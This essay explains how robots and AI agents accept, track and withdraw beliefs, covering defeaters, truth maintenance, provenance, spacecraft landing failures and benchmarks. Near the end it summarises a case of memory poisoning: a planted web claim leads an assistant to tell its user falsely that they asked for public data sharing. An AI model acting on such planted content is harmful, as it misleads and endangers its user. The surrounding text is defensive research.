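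When no starting state fits, at least one observation must be wrong. The method then discards only enough observations to remove the conflict, so restoring any one of them would bring it back. If there are several ways to do this, it keeps the observations that the designer has ranked as more reliable. The ranking may simply favour newer observations. Hunter and Delgrande adopt this convention for convenience and acknowledge that others have criticized it. REBA, by contrast, keeps every observation.

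Hunter and Delgrande assume that actions never fail, which makes their method awkward for grasping. Suppose the camera reports a pot on the hob, the robot tries to grasp it, and the wrist sensor then registers an empty gripper. Under their assumption, a grasp always picks up a pot that is on the hob, so the two observations conflict. If the robot prefers the newer one, it discards the camera's report and concludes that the pot was never there, because it cannot consider the obvious explanation that the grasp failed.

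A strict ranking also doesn't account for how many sources disagree with the best one. Suppose the wrist sensor is right 95% of the time and indicates that the gripper is holding the pot, while two cameras, each right 90% of the time, indicate that it is not. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the probability that the gripper is holding the pot is 0.19. A rule that always keeps the most reliable observation would still accept the wrist sensor's report.

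### Fixing the rule before the evidence arrives

The system can use rankings to decide between reports, but some messages contain no evidence. If three language-model agents agree that the pot is in the gripper but none has consulted a sensor, the system should not count their agreement as three reports. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) addresses this with rules that the designer publishes before the discussion begins. A contract lists the kinds of evidence that may change the recorded probabilities and the exact change that each kind permits. It also orders these triggers by priority and specifies a fallback for when none applies.

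A program called the router holds the probabilities, so the agents can't alter them directly. When messages arrive, the router extracts any evidence, such as signed sensor readings, and checks that it is valid. If any triggers apply, the router selects the one with the highest priority, verifies that valid evidence supports it, makes the permitted change and records which evidence justified it. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

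Alqithami works through a case in which an agent gives a news claim a probability of 0.60. Another agent insists that everyone agrees the claim is false, but offers no evidence. The fallback mixes the old probability with an even split:

$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.59$$

The agent becomes slightly less confident, but the claim remains the more likely option. Ten rounds of such insistence would bring it down to about 0.53 and no amount would push it below 0.50. Then somebody supplies a valid citation that contradicts the claim. The contract's formula for this trigger lowers the probability to

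$$\frac{0.59}{0.59 + 4 \times 0.41} \approx 0.265$$

and the router now ranks the claim as probably false.

Valid evidence can still be wrong or irrelevant, and Alqithami states that the contract does not establish truth. An item may have been correct when someone issued it but no longer apply, so triggers must require evidence that is recent enough and concerns the right case.

In the experiments, the contract kept the agents' answers unchanged on 3,000 test items whose messages contained no valid evidence. On 200 scientific claims for which evidence was available, it reached 53.0% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the baseline and 61.5% for a system that simply answered from retrieved passages. The contract improved 20 answers and worsened 12, too small a difference to show that it helped. A robot designer could reasonably adopt such a contract to stop unsupported messages from changing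 the accepted state, but these results give no reason to expect it to make the robot's beliefs more accurate.

### Giving one channel a veto

*Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (Heckman, Biggie and colleagues, 2026) tests an acceptance rule on recorded sensor data from real streets and rooms. A vision-language model labels objects for a robot's map, for example "this is a car". Its confidence scores are unreliable and can be high even when the label is wrong. A second channel, which the paper calls geometric, also labels parts of the scene, but it has a smaller vocabulary and its error rates are better understood.

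For every claim, the software first checks the geometric channel's report about the same object at the same moment. If the two contradict each other, the claim goes into a queue of disagreements instead of the map, and the software does not add it later even if the geometric channel comes to agree. If the geometric channel agrees or has no report, the software weights the claim by how often the model has been right about that class before. Each object starts at even odds, and one fairly strong claim moves the probability by about 0.1. If a single claim would change the estimate drastically, the software holds it until more evidence arrives or a time limit passes. A label counts as committed to the map when its probability reaches 0.5.

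On KITTI-360, a set of recordings from a car driving through streets, 99.7% of the "car" labels that this rule committed were correct, compared with 43.9% with the weighting but without the veto. However, the geometric channel in this test was the dataset's own set of correct labels, which the experimenters also used to score the map. The rule could therefore reject wrong claims by checking them against the correct answers.

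Heckman and colleagues also ran the test with Mask2Former, an existing program that labels images and makes mistakes of its own. This is closer to what a robot would have, and the results for cars held up well:

| Label | Correct labels, answer key as veto | Correct labels, Mask2Former as veto | Objects found, answer key | Objects found, Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 99.7% | 98.3% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
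| Pedestrian | 21.2% | 18.7% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Traffic sign | 60.8% | 53.2% | 87.7% | 53.2% |

About four in five committed "pedestrian" labels were wrong even with the answer key, so the figure for cars is a poor guide to how the rule performs overall. The last two columns show the effect of a veto that can be wrong. When Mask2Former replaced the answer key, the map lost more than a third of the traffic signs it had contained. In a kitchen, a false label that puts a child in front of the sink would delay the robot, but if a veto removed a correct one, someone could be scalded. A designer might therefore let the geometric channel block the claim "the way is clear" but not the claim "a child is there".

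### The touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators reconstructed the loss from designs and tests. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory Special Review Board, 2000) concluded that the probable cause was an early shutdown of the descent engines, after the software treated a brief signal from a leg sensor as a landing.

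Each of the lander's three legs had a ground-contact sensor. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and accepted "the lander has touched down" when one sensor indicated contact in two consecutive readings. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, more than a kilometre up, and this could briefly trigger a sensor. In tests, most of these false signals lasted long enough to produce two consecutive readings.

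The engineers knew about the false signals. A system requirement barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, but it didn't describe the signals that were the reason for the delay. The same requirement had the software start reading the sensors well before then, to keep the processor load steady. The software stored any touchdown it detected in these early readings and never cleared the entry. At an altitude of 40 metres, it began to act on the stored value and would have shut down the engines immediately. The lander, then descending at about 13 metres per second, would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

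The acceptance rule requiring two consecutive readings failed for the same reason as the gripper controller's repeated report. Two readings from one sensor, a hundredth of a second apart, share nearly all their causes of error. A calculation with a sensible prior would have been grounds to reject the result. High above the ground, the chance that the lander had landed was almost zero. If we take that chance as one in a million and assume that contact made the signal a thousand times more likely, the probability that it had landed, given the signal, would still have been only about one in a thousand.

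The other rules would have caught the error at different points. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, later no-contact readings from the same sensor would have replaced the earlier contact reading. Hunter and Delgrande's method would also have discarded the early signal if newer observations took priority. A contract in Alqithami's style could have required the contact readings to date from the last 12 metres. The actual requirement restricted only when the software could use the data, so it could still use an old reading at the permitted time. A veto like Heckman and colleagues' would have checked the signal against the lander's altitude. The software could have made that check even at the very end, because its own estimate put the lander 40 metres up when it began to act on the touchdown entry.

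A rule that works is easy to pick once the fault is known, but a stricter rule would have had its own risks. The engines had to stop promptly after a real landing, or they could have tipped the lander over. Requiring all three sensors to agree would have filtered out a false signal from one leg, but it could also have delayed the shutdown on sloping ground, where one leg may touch well before the others.

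## Reasons that overturn an accepted proposition

An accepted proposition needs a rule for accepting it and a rule for withdrawing it. Mars Polar Lander's software had a rule for accepting that the lander had touched down but none for withdrawing that proposition. Philosophers call reasoning *defeasible* when new information can remove the support for its conclusions, and they call a reason that removes this support a *defeater*.

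In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, the philosopher John Pollock describes OSCAR, a program that draws provisional conclusions from what an agent perceives and withdraws them when it finds a defeater. OSCAR writes perceptions, desires and conclusions as the same kind of formula but labels each with its type, because different inferences follow from them. A percept of a red object gives the agent a reason to conclude that the object is red, but a desire for the object to be red does not.

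### Where a defeater attacks

The robot's software starts from the premise that the controller reported success for this grasp. Such reports are usually right, so the software infers that the gripper is holding the pot.

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. If the wrist sensor registers no added weight as the arm lifts, the pot is probably still on the hob. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. Suppose a technician finds that the gauge measuring the gap between the fingers is out of calibration. The controller relies on this gauge, so the controller's report no longer supports the conclusion, but the bad gauge is no reason to think that the grasp failed. Pollock's example is an object that looks red under red lights. The lighting makes the object's appearance poor evidence of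 its colour, but the object may still be red.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a test of defeasible reasoning for language models, also includes *undermining*, which attacks a premise. In the kitchen, the message may turn out to carry the number of the previous grasp, in which case the controller has not reported on the current grasp.

| Attack | Target | Pot example | Sensible next step |
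|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The conclusion | The wrist sensor registers no added weight. | Look at the pot. |
| Undercutting | The inference | The finger gauge is out of calibration. | Use a source that doesn't depend on the gauge. |
| Undermining | The premise | The message belongs to the previous grasp. | Ask the controller for a new report. |

Software that only marks the proposition as "doubtful" can't choose among these steps, because asking the controller again makes sense if the message was old but not if the gauge is bad.

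The probabilities differ too. If the gauge is so far out that the controller returns "success" equally often after good and failed grasps, the report carries no information, and the probability that the gripper is holding the pot falls from the earlier 0.957 back to 0.70. A rebutting defeater can push it lower. Suppose that the wrist sensor registers no weight in 5% of good grasps and 90% of failed ones, and that its errors are independent of the controller's. If the gauge works, the controller's success report and the empty wrist reading together give

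$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.10 \times 0.90} \approx 0.55$$

If the gauge is also bad, only the wrist reading counts and the probability falls to 0.11.

### How OSCAR decides which arguments stand

OSCAR keeps every argument it has constructed so far, including those that defeat others. It labels them "defeated" or "undefeated" under two conditions:

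1. If any argument that defeats *A* is undefeated, *A* is defeated.
2. If every argument that defeats *A* is defeated, *A* is undefeated.

An argument with no defeaters meets the second condition automatically. OSCAR labels as many arguments as it can without breaking either condition. When there are several ways to do this, an argument counts as undefeated only if it is undefeated in all of them. A belief is justified if an undefeated argument supports it.

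Some arguments cannot consistently be labelled either defeated or undefeated. Suppose a message arrives over a data link saying that the link corrupts every message. If the argument for trusting the message is undefeated, it defeats itself. If it is defeated, no undefeated argument opposes it, so it should be undefeated. OSCAR leaves such an argument unlabelled, and the belief it supports is not justified.

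An attack does not always succeed. In ASPIC+, the formal framework that Deveci and colleagues use, a ranking of premises and rules determines whether certain attacks count as defeats. A designer could use such a ranking so that evidence from the wrist sensor can defeat evidence from the controller, but not the reverse.

### When a defeater is itself defeated

Pollock gives an example in which an object named Fred first looks red to him. Someone then tells him that he is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. This would normally be a reason to think that Fred has changed colour, which would defeat the conclusion that Fred is still red. But Pollock knows that looking blue through these glasses is a poor sign of being blue. That knowledge defeats the argument for blue and so restores the argument for red, which Pollock calls reinstatement.

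The same thing can happen with the pot:

- *A*: The controller reported success, so the gripper is holding the pot.
- *B*: The service log lists the finger gauge as out of calibration, so the controller's report does not support this.
- *C*: The log entry gives the serial number of an old gauge that a technician has since replaced, so it does not apply to the present one.

Nothing defeats *C*, so *B* is defeated. *B* was the only argument against *A*, so *A* is undefeated, and the software can accept that the gripper is holding the pot.

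Reinstatement restores the old support without adding any. The probability returns to 0.957 because *C* is evidence about the gauge, not the pot. The software can restore *A* only if it still has it, so it should mark defeated arguments as defeated rather than delete them.

### When two reasons defeat each other

If the controller's report and the empty wrist reading are equally strong, each rebuts the other, so there are two possible labellings. In one, the controller's argument is undefeated and the wrist sensor's is defeated, and in the other it is the reverse. Neither argument is undefeated in both labellings, so the software withholds the proposition.

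A third report of equal strength wouldn't break the tie. If the camera also indicates that the gripper is holding the pot, the wrist sensor's argument still defeats both opposing arguments in one labelling and loses to them in the other. The rule disregards the number of reports on each side, so repeated reports with a shared error add no weight, but neither does agreement between independent sources. To break the tie, the robot needs a stronger reason or one that undercuts one side, such as a camera image of the wrist sensor's cable hanging loose.

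Another common method gives the same results as OSCAR on simple ties but accepts fewer arguments in some longer disputes. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) uses it in LARA, a language for writing research claims and objections so that a program can check them. The program first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then marks every argument attacked by an accepted one as defeated, accepts any whose attackers are all defeated, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The remaining arguments are undecided.

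Suppose the service log lists the present gauge as out of calibration, and two later records conflict about what a technician did this morning. One records that she recalibrated the gauge, the other that she left it alone and replaced the whole gripper. The records defeat each other, but either would make the calibration warning out of date. In OSCAR the warning is defeated in both labellings, so OSCAR accepts the controller's report. LARA's method has to start from an unattacked argument, and neither the records nor the warning provide one, so it leaves the report undecided. OSCAR gives the better answer if one of the two records must be right. If both might concern a different robot, the gauge could still be bad, and withholding the proposition requires only another look at the pot.

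### The passing of time

"The gripper was holding the pot at 10:00:05" doesn't become false later. "The gripper is still holding the pot" needs an inference from the earlier time to the present, and this inference weakens as time passes. OSCAR gives it the strength

$$2d^{\Delta t} - 1$$

where Δ*t* is the time since the earlier proposition held and *d* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.99 per second, the strength is 0.81 after 10 seconds and 0.48 after 30. It reaches zero after 69 seconds, and OSCAR then stops using the inference.

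Pollock treats the passage of time as weakening a reason, not as a separate defeater, but in a robot's records it has the same effect as an undercutting defeater. After a minute without a new reading, the old reading no longer shows that the gripper is holding the pot, though the delay doesn't suggest that the pot has fallen.

Pollock's published code uses the same constant for every proposition it projects forward. A robot needs several constants, because the floor can stop being clear within seconds, while the hob will be in the same place next year. Rens's expected lifetimes suit a robot better because they differ from one observation to another.

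A robot should update its beliefs as soon as it knows of an event that changes the facts. If it opens its fingers at 10:00:20, there is one argument that it is still holding the pot, because it was holding it 15 seconds ago, and another that it has let go. If these arguments defeated each other, the software would withhold judgment on whether the robot was still holding the pot. OSCAR therefore has a rule that knowledge of a sufficient cause for a change undercuts the assumption that nothing has changed. Pollock applies this rule to the Yale shooting problem, in which someone fires a loaded gun at a man who was alive a moment ago. OSCAR provisionally concludes that the man dies.

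### What to store with the proposition

The record of an accepted proposition should include the defeaters the system has found, each with its type, source, time and current status. It should also include possible defeaters the designer knows about, even if there is no sign of them yet.

LARA builds the second list into its rules. Each type of inference that later findings can overturn comes with "critical questions", and the checker rejects an argument if a mandatory question is unanswered. He and Liu's example is a claim that a new method improves accuracy. For an argument from a controlled experiment, the policy in that example requires answers about randomization, statistical power, and whether the result holds on other data. In the first version, nobody has answered the last question, so the claim has no complete argument and gets the status "gap". The second version includes the missing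 evidence, but a recorded experiment in which the improvement vanished undercuts the argument, and the claim becomes "defeated".

For a robot, this distinction separates "nobody has checked for a cloth" from "the camera has found a cloth". The system may withhold the proposition in both cases, but in the first a glance at the handle may be enough to settle it. For the kitchen robot, the record could look like this:

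| Possible defeater | Type | Last checked | Result | Who may clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrist sensor registers no added weight. | Rebutting | 10:00:06 | Weight registered | The wrist sensor's program, after a new reading |
| The finger gauge is out of calibration. | Undercutting | 08:10 | Found in the service log, then cleared because the entry concerns the old gauge | A technician |
| The message belongs to an earlier grasp. | Undermining | 10:00:05 | Numbers match | The program that receives messages |
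| A cloth covers the handle. | Undercutting | Never | Unknown | The camera's program or the cook |
| The last observation is too old. | Undercutting | 10:00:07 | One second old | Nobody; the robot needs a new observation |

The times matter because a check can go out of date like any other observation. A cook may drape a cloth over the handle just after the camera finds none, so "no cloth" needs an age limit too.

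The last column prevents a source from clearing doubts about itself. If the controller could remove the calibration warning by sending "grasp succeeded" again, the warning would be useless. The person or program that clears a defeater should add a reason against it, with a source and a time, and leave the original entry in place. If the technician later discovers that she misread the serial number, her reason is defeated and the warning takes effect again under the same rule. The software must then withdraw whatever it derived from the proposition.

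### How well language models diagnose defeat

A designer might use a language model for this bookkeeping. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 generated problems, 120 for each of twelve tasks. In the diagnosis task, a model receives a list of premises and rules with meaningless names such as `ko9`, and an unjustified claim. It must give the claim's status and find every point where the claim's support fails. For each failure, it must name the defeater and the type of attack, and sometimes explain why a counterattack on the defeater does not work. In one problem, the support fails in three places, one for each type of attack, and two of the defeaters survive counterattacks. A conventional program checks the reference answers, and a response counts as complete only if every part matches.

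The best result was 60.8%, or 73 of the 120 problems, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the strongest model over all twelve tasks, with 82.4%, but it completed only 57.5% of the diagnoses, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Partial scores were about 94 out of 100 for both models, so they found most of each diagnosis even when they got part of it wrong. A high partial score is of little use in a robot if the part it misses is the reason not to rely on the grasp.

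Deveci and colleagues also examined 1,878 failed diagnoses from 20 configurations of other models. At least 1,418 contained a wrong judgment, and another 416 were correct but incomplete. The study did not include Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary ones, so it doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

Deveci and colleagues trained a small model using the benchmark's automatic scoring as a reward, which raised its success on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that require constructing an argument. On the six tasks that include diagnosis, success rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. On Belief-R, a separate test written in ordinary language, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it, and training did not change this.

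*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) tests a related skill, repairing a set of rules. Its problems come from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. In 300 of the 336 test problems, the model must supply a missing fact or rule. In the other 36, it is given a wrong prediction and must supply an exception that removes it while keeping every other prediction. Two of the six models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved every problem with both prompt styles. The other four failed 1,054 times, but only 36 of those failures were valid answers that didn't solve the problem. The rest broke the required answer format or ran into the length limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, solved 133 problems with one prompt style and all 336 with the other.

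These scores are weak evidence about diagnosing defeat because the problems are too easy. Cooper and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve all of them, since an exception that names only the case at hand is enough. They are developing a version in which the exception must also cover similar cases.

When a robot learns that an accepted proposition was wrong, it must judge how widely the reason applies. Suppose it learns that the controller reported a successful grasp when the fingers had closed on a cloth on the handle. If the robot makes an exception only for that grasp, it will repeat the mistake with the next cloth. If it stops trusting all of the controller's reports, it loses evidence that is usually good. It should doubt the controller's reports of success only when there is a cloth on the handle.

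Once someone has written down the premises, rules and attacks, a conventional program can compute the statuses exactly, as ArgGYM's does. A language model may be more useful for suggesting defeaters the designer left out, for example by noticing a cloth in a camera image. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can do this.

### Missing defeaters and unfinished reasoning

No designer can list every defeater in advance. The kitchen record has no entry for the pot's handle breaking off, which would leave the fingers closed on the right object but the water still on the hob. OSCAR has a general rule that undercuts a percept under any condition that makes it unreliable, but to apply the rule, OSCAR needs to know how often the percept is right under that condition. He and Liu state that LARA's statuses describe only the case that someone has declared, and don't establish that a claim is true.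 A robot that has found no defeater should never record that none exists.

Reasoning about known information can also take too long. Pollock distinguishes conclusions that are justified by the arguments constructed so far from those that would survive every possible argument, which he calls warranted. For rules as expressive as first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no program can produce all the warranted conclusions and only those. Under certain conditions on its rules, OSCAR eventually reaches the right verdict on each proposition and keeps it, but it may never be able to determine that a verdict is final. More reasoning can overturn a conclusion even without new information. Pollock holds that an agent must act on the conclusions that are justified at the time.

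A robot can keep the problem smaller by using a fixed list of arguments, but OSCAR's rule may still require it to consider many labellings. For example, 20 separate pairs of mutually defeating arguments have 2<sup>20</sup> labellings, more than a million. LARA's more cautious method avoids this, and its running time grows only moderately with the number of arguments, which is a practical reason to prefer it on a moving robot.

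The defeater may also be wrong. A false calibration warning might only make the robot put down a pot it was holding properly. But if a false warning discredits the camera that detected a child by the sink, the robot may lose its only evidence of the child. The harm is greatest when the software discards all later reports from the source, because those reports could have corrected the error.

### The rejected altimeter on Hakuto-R

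The Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander tried to land on the Moon on 26 April 2023. A month later, ispace (2023), the Tokyo company behind the mission, published its analysis of the flight data. The lander had slowed to less than one metre per second in a vertical position, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface, and it then fell and crashed. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the onboard computer had determined that the lander was already on the ground.

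The error began when the lander flew over a cliff about 3 kilometres high, which ispace believes was the rim of a crater. The ground dropped away, so the altitude measured by the laser rangefinder rose sharply. According to ispace's explanation, quoted by Digital Trends, the gap between this measurement and the software's estimate was larger than expected. The software attributed the gap to a faulty sensor reading and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on, although the rangefinder had been right, as Mehta points out in *Moon Monday #129*.

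In Pollock's terms, the measurement and the estimate were rebutting defeaters for each other. The software resolved the conflict by accepting an undercutting defeater for the measurement, the claim that the rangefinder was faulty. Its only evidence for the fault was the conflict itself, which a wrong estimate or a drop in the ground could explain equally well.

TechPlugged's *ispace*, a news summary of the findings, reports that the company added the filter in case the sensor hardware malfunctioned. Without it, a rangefinder that really had failed could have corrupted the altitude estimate.

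A list of possible defeaters could have included "the ground drops by 3 kilometres here". With that entry and a terrain map of the route, the software could have defeated the claim that the sensor was faulty and reinstated the measurement. However, ispace had chosen a new landing site and its preparations did not take enough account of the terrain on the way there, so its planners might well have left the cliff off the list too.

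A rule for clearing the defeater would have required less foresight. The software could have kept recording the rangefinder's data without relying on them, and tested whether they changed as expected from the lander's motion. A long run of consistent readings would have given reason to doubt that the sensor was broken. However, a sensor that always reads 3 kilometres too high would also pass this test.

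A simpler rule of always accepting the sensor reading over the estimate would have failed on Mars Polar Lander, where the sensor was wrong and the estimate was right. Always accepting the estimate would have failed on Hakuto-R, where the sensor was right and the estimate was wrong.

For its second mission, ispace modified the software and chose the approach to the landing site more carefully, its chief technology officer Ryo Ujiie said in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, but the second lander also crashed.

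## Recording where each proposition came from

Suppose the technician discovers at 10:00:08 that she misread the serial number in the service log. The finger gauge is out of calibration after all, so the controller's report no longer supports the proposition that the gripper is holding the pot. The software must now find whatever else it derived from that report and check whether the proposition has other support. It can do this only if it has recorded the *provenance* of its propositions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that keep records from one task to the next, defines provenance as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced an item.

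### A record for the pot

At 10:00:07, before the technician's discovery, the full record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition | The gripper is holding the pot. |
| Status | Accepted at 10:00:07 |
| First set of reasons | The controller reported success for this grasp, with a finger gap of 2 cm, at 10:00:05 over the gripper's data link. |
| Second set of reasons | The wrist sensor registered a load of 20 newtons at 10:00:06, and the camera registered the pot rising with the hand at 10:00:06. |
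| Supporting propositions | For the first set: the finger gauge is in calibration, and the message belongs to this grasp. For the second: the object in the image is the pot. |
| Processing versions | Controller program 4.2 with the gauge's calibration table of 3 March; load program 1.8 with a threshold of 10 newtons; object detector 2.3 |
| Possible defeaters | The robot's list, with the time and result of each check |
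| Period of validity | Until 10:00:11, unless a new observation extends it; ends at once if the fingers open |
| Used for | "The front ring of the hob is free"; the plan to carry the pot to the sink |

The processing versions help developers correct old mistakes. If they find that detector 2.3 confuses pots with pans, they can search for every proposition that relied on it.

The two sets of reasons are alternatives. Every member of a set must hold for the set to count, but one complete set is enough. Let *H* be the proposition, *G* the controller's report, *W* the weight and *C* the camera's report. Leaving out the supporting propositions, the structure is

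$$H \leftarrow G \vee (W \wedge C)$$

Each record cites the records it rests on, so together they form a *derivation graph*. Its arrows run from reports through conclusions to the steps of the plan. A record with no arrows leading into it, such as a raw sensor reading, is a *root*. If every record can cite only older ones, the graph has no loops.

### Withdrawing the gripper's report

Suppose the robot has also concluded from the 2 cm finger gap that its fingers are around the thick middle of the handle. The plan allows the arm to move at normal speed only with that grip. The software follows the arrows forward from the controller's report and re-examines each record it reaches. The last column of the table shows what happens if the camera's report also fails, for instance because steam covered the lens.

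| Record | Rests on | Without the gripper's report | Without the camera's report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller sent "grasp succeeded". | Nothing earlier | Stays in the log | Stays in the log |
| The fingers are around the thick middle of the handle. | *G* | Withheld | Withheld |
| The gripper is holding the pot. | *G*, or *W* with *C* | Accepted | Withheld |
| The front ring of the hob is free. | *H* | Accepted | Withheld |
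| Plan: carry the pot to the sink. | *H* | Stands | Loses its premise |
| Plan: move at normal speed. | *H* and the position of the fingers | Loses its premise; the arm must go slowly | Loses its premise |

The software has to pass these changes to the program moving the arm. Otherwise the arm will continue at the old speed even after the planner has corrected the plan. If *H* itself is no longer accepted, the planner needs an action that is safe whether or not the pot is in the gripper, such as holding the hand still while the camera takes a new image.

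A proposition that is still accepted after a report is withdrawn may be less certain than before. The wrist sensor has the same error rates as the controller, so if the software counts only these two sources, withdrawing the controller's report lowers the probability of *H* from 0.995 to 0.957. This is still above a threshold of 0.95, but the robot would have to delay a plan that required 0.99.

The graph also needs to distinguish what supported a record from what merely led to it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing how AI agents reach their results, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. In the kitchen, the arm lifted because the controller had reported success, and only then could the wrist sensor register a load. If the software recorded this sequence as support, discarding the controller's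 report would also discard the weight reading, even though the load on the wrist is good evidence whatever prompted the lift.

The opposite mistake is to overlook real support. The camera's program may have been unable to distinguish a pot from a shadow, and classified the object as a pot because the controller had just reported a grasp. In that case *C* depends partly on *G* and must be recomputed without it.

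### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle described a program for this kind of bookkeeping, a *truth maintenance system*, in 1979. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer explains that a problem solver draws inferences and the truth maintenance system records them with their justifications. A system like Doyle's labels every statement either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). De Kleer warns against confusing lack of belief in a statement with belief in its negation, so the label "out" alone does not distinguish a withheld statement from a rejected one.

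When the system marks the controller's report as out, it also marks the position of the fingers as out. It leaves *H* in because it finds the second justification for it. The system keeps the inferences it has marked as out, so it can restore them without deriving them again if the technician changes her mind again.

The system must avoid circular support. The robot inferred that the front ring is free because the gripper is holding the pot. A programmer might add the reverse rule, that a free ring supports the belief that the gripper is holding the pot. If both original sets of reasons for *H* then failed, each proposition would still have the other as a supporter. A program that checked only for a supporter marked "in" would keep both forever, so the system has to trace support back to a report or an assumption.

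A system like Doyle's keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If it meets a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions responsible and changes one of them. De Kleer's alternative labels every statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let *g*, *w* and *c* be the assumptions that the controller's report, the wrist sensor and the camera are correct, and let *T* be the proposition about the thick middle of the handle. Then

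$$\mathrm{label}(H) = \{\{g\}, \{w, c\}\}, \qquad \mathrm{label}(T) = \{\{g\}\}$$

To find which propositions hold without *g*, the software checks each label for a set containing only the remaining assumptions. *H*'s label has such a set, but *T*'s does not.

This method can also handle conflicting evidence without immediately deciding which source is right. Suppose a second camera, on the ceiling, reports the pot still on the hob, and let *k* be the assumption that it is correct. The system records {*g*, *k*} and {*w*, *c*, *k*} as sets of assumptions that cannot all be true, which de Kleer calls "nogoods". "The floor is dry" depends on none of these assumptions, so it stays usable. An error in the ceiling camera alone would explain the whole conflict, but if that camera is right, the controller must be wrong and so must either the wrist sensor or the first camera. Unless those errors share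 a cause, it makes sense to suspect the ceiling camera first. De Kleer's earlier program for finding faults in electronic circuits used the same approach, assuming that each component worked and, when its predictions conflicted, tracing the fault to the components those predictions depended on.

With only 20 assumptions, one label can contain up to 184,756 sets, none of which includes another. De Kleer recommends his method for tasks where the program must explore a reasonable fraction of the possible solutions. A robot carrying a pot usually needs only its current best account, which Doyle's design provides with less computation. Labels are worth computing mainly for diagnosing faults.

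### Counting evidence by its source

A second success report raises the probability of *H* from 0.957 to 0.995 only if its errors are independent of the first report's, and this may not be clear from the messages alone. For example, a "grasp monitor" could read the same finger gauge and send its own success message, with its own name and time. The derivation graph would show that both messages depend on one measurement.

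*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such shared origins matter. It studies language-model agents that change computer systems, for example by restarting jobs or deleting files. A *commit gate* checks each proposed action before it takes effect. In the simulation, many proposals were unsafe because something had changed, such as an approval being withdrawn, while some of the data still showed the old state. The benchmark's 2,880 scenarios, built from 48 task templates, include outdated data, partial updates and other faults.

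Every proposal had to pass two checks. For the first, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, read the data through a second interface to the same upstream source the agent had used. For the second, the experimenters varied the model and the source separately. The table shows the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed both checks.

| Second check | Same upstream source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
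| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced false approvals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for changing the model. The gap was widest when the shared source was out of date. Two different models reading that source approved 81.7% of the unsafe proposals, compared with 7.3% when the second model read the independent source. That 7.3% rose to 41.4% when every source was out of date.

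The pair with different models and different sources had the lowest figure in the table, but it safely completed only 27.5% of the tasks over all scenarios. Its second model, Phi-4-mini, wrongly rejected 62.8% of safe proposals when it read the independent source. Using Qwen3-4B twice on different sources safely completed 45.3% of the tasks, compared with 40.6% for two different models sharing a source, and let through fewer unsafe actions.

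An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions about financial tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table behind them and 20% when it read a correct, independent one. Another test used a working database. With the independent source, unsafe actions fell from 9.3% to 5.6% of 216 episodes, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In 36 of those episodes, the experimenters changed the database after the last check, and every gate that used only models let through the same twelve unsafe actions.

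Despite these mixed results, the main experiment gives good reason to record origins. Zheng and colleagues recommend attaching an identifier, the upstream sources, the observation time and the source's health to every result. Checks with a common origin should then count as a single point of failure, even if different models perform them. Their simulation supplied the origins, but a robot's engineers would have to trace the wiring and software to find them.

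### Stored, authenticated, supported and true

A record may seem better supported than it is because the software has kept it for a long time. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, describe an AI assistant that reads a web page with a planted claim that its user likes to share data publicly. The assistant saves a summary of the page in the user's profile. In a later session, it retrieves the summary without the page and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

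He and Yu separate four properties that this assistant confused. For the kitchen robot they would be:

- *Stored*: the software's current records include "the gripper is holding the pot".
- *Authenticated*: a cryptographic signature shows that the success message came from the gripper controller.
- *Supported*: the evidence satisfies the rule for accepting the proposition.
- *True*: the gripper is holding the pot.

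Just as attestation does not guarantee acceptance, none of the first three guarantees the fourth. "Supported" is close in meaning to "accepted" in a robot's planner, but He and Yu's rules govern what an assistant may tell people about itself, its user and their interactions.

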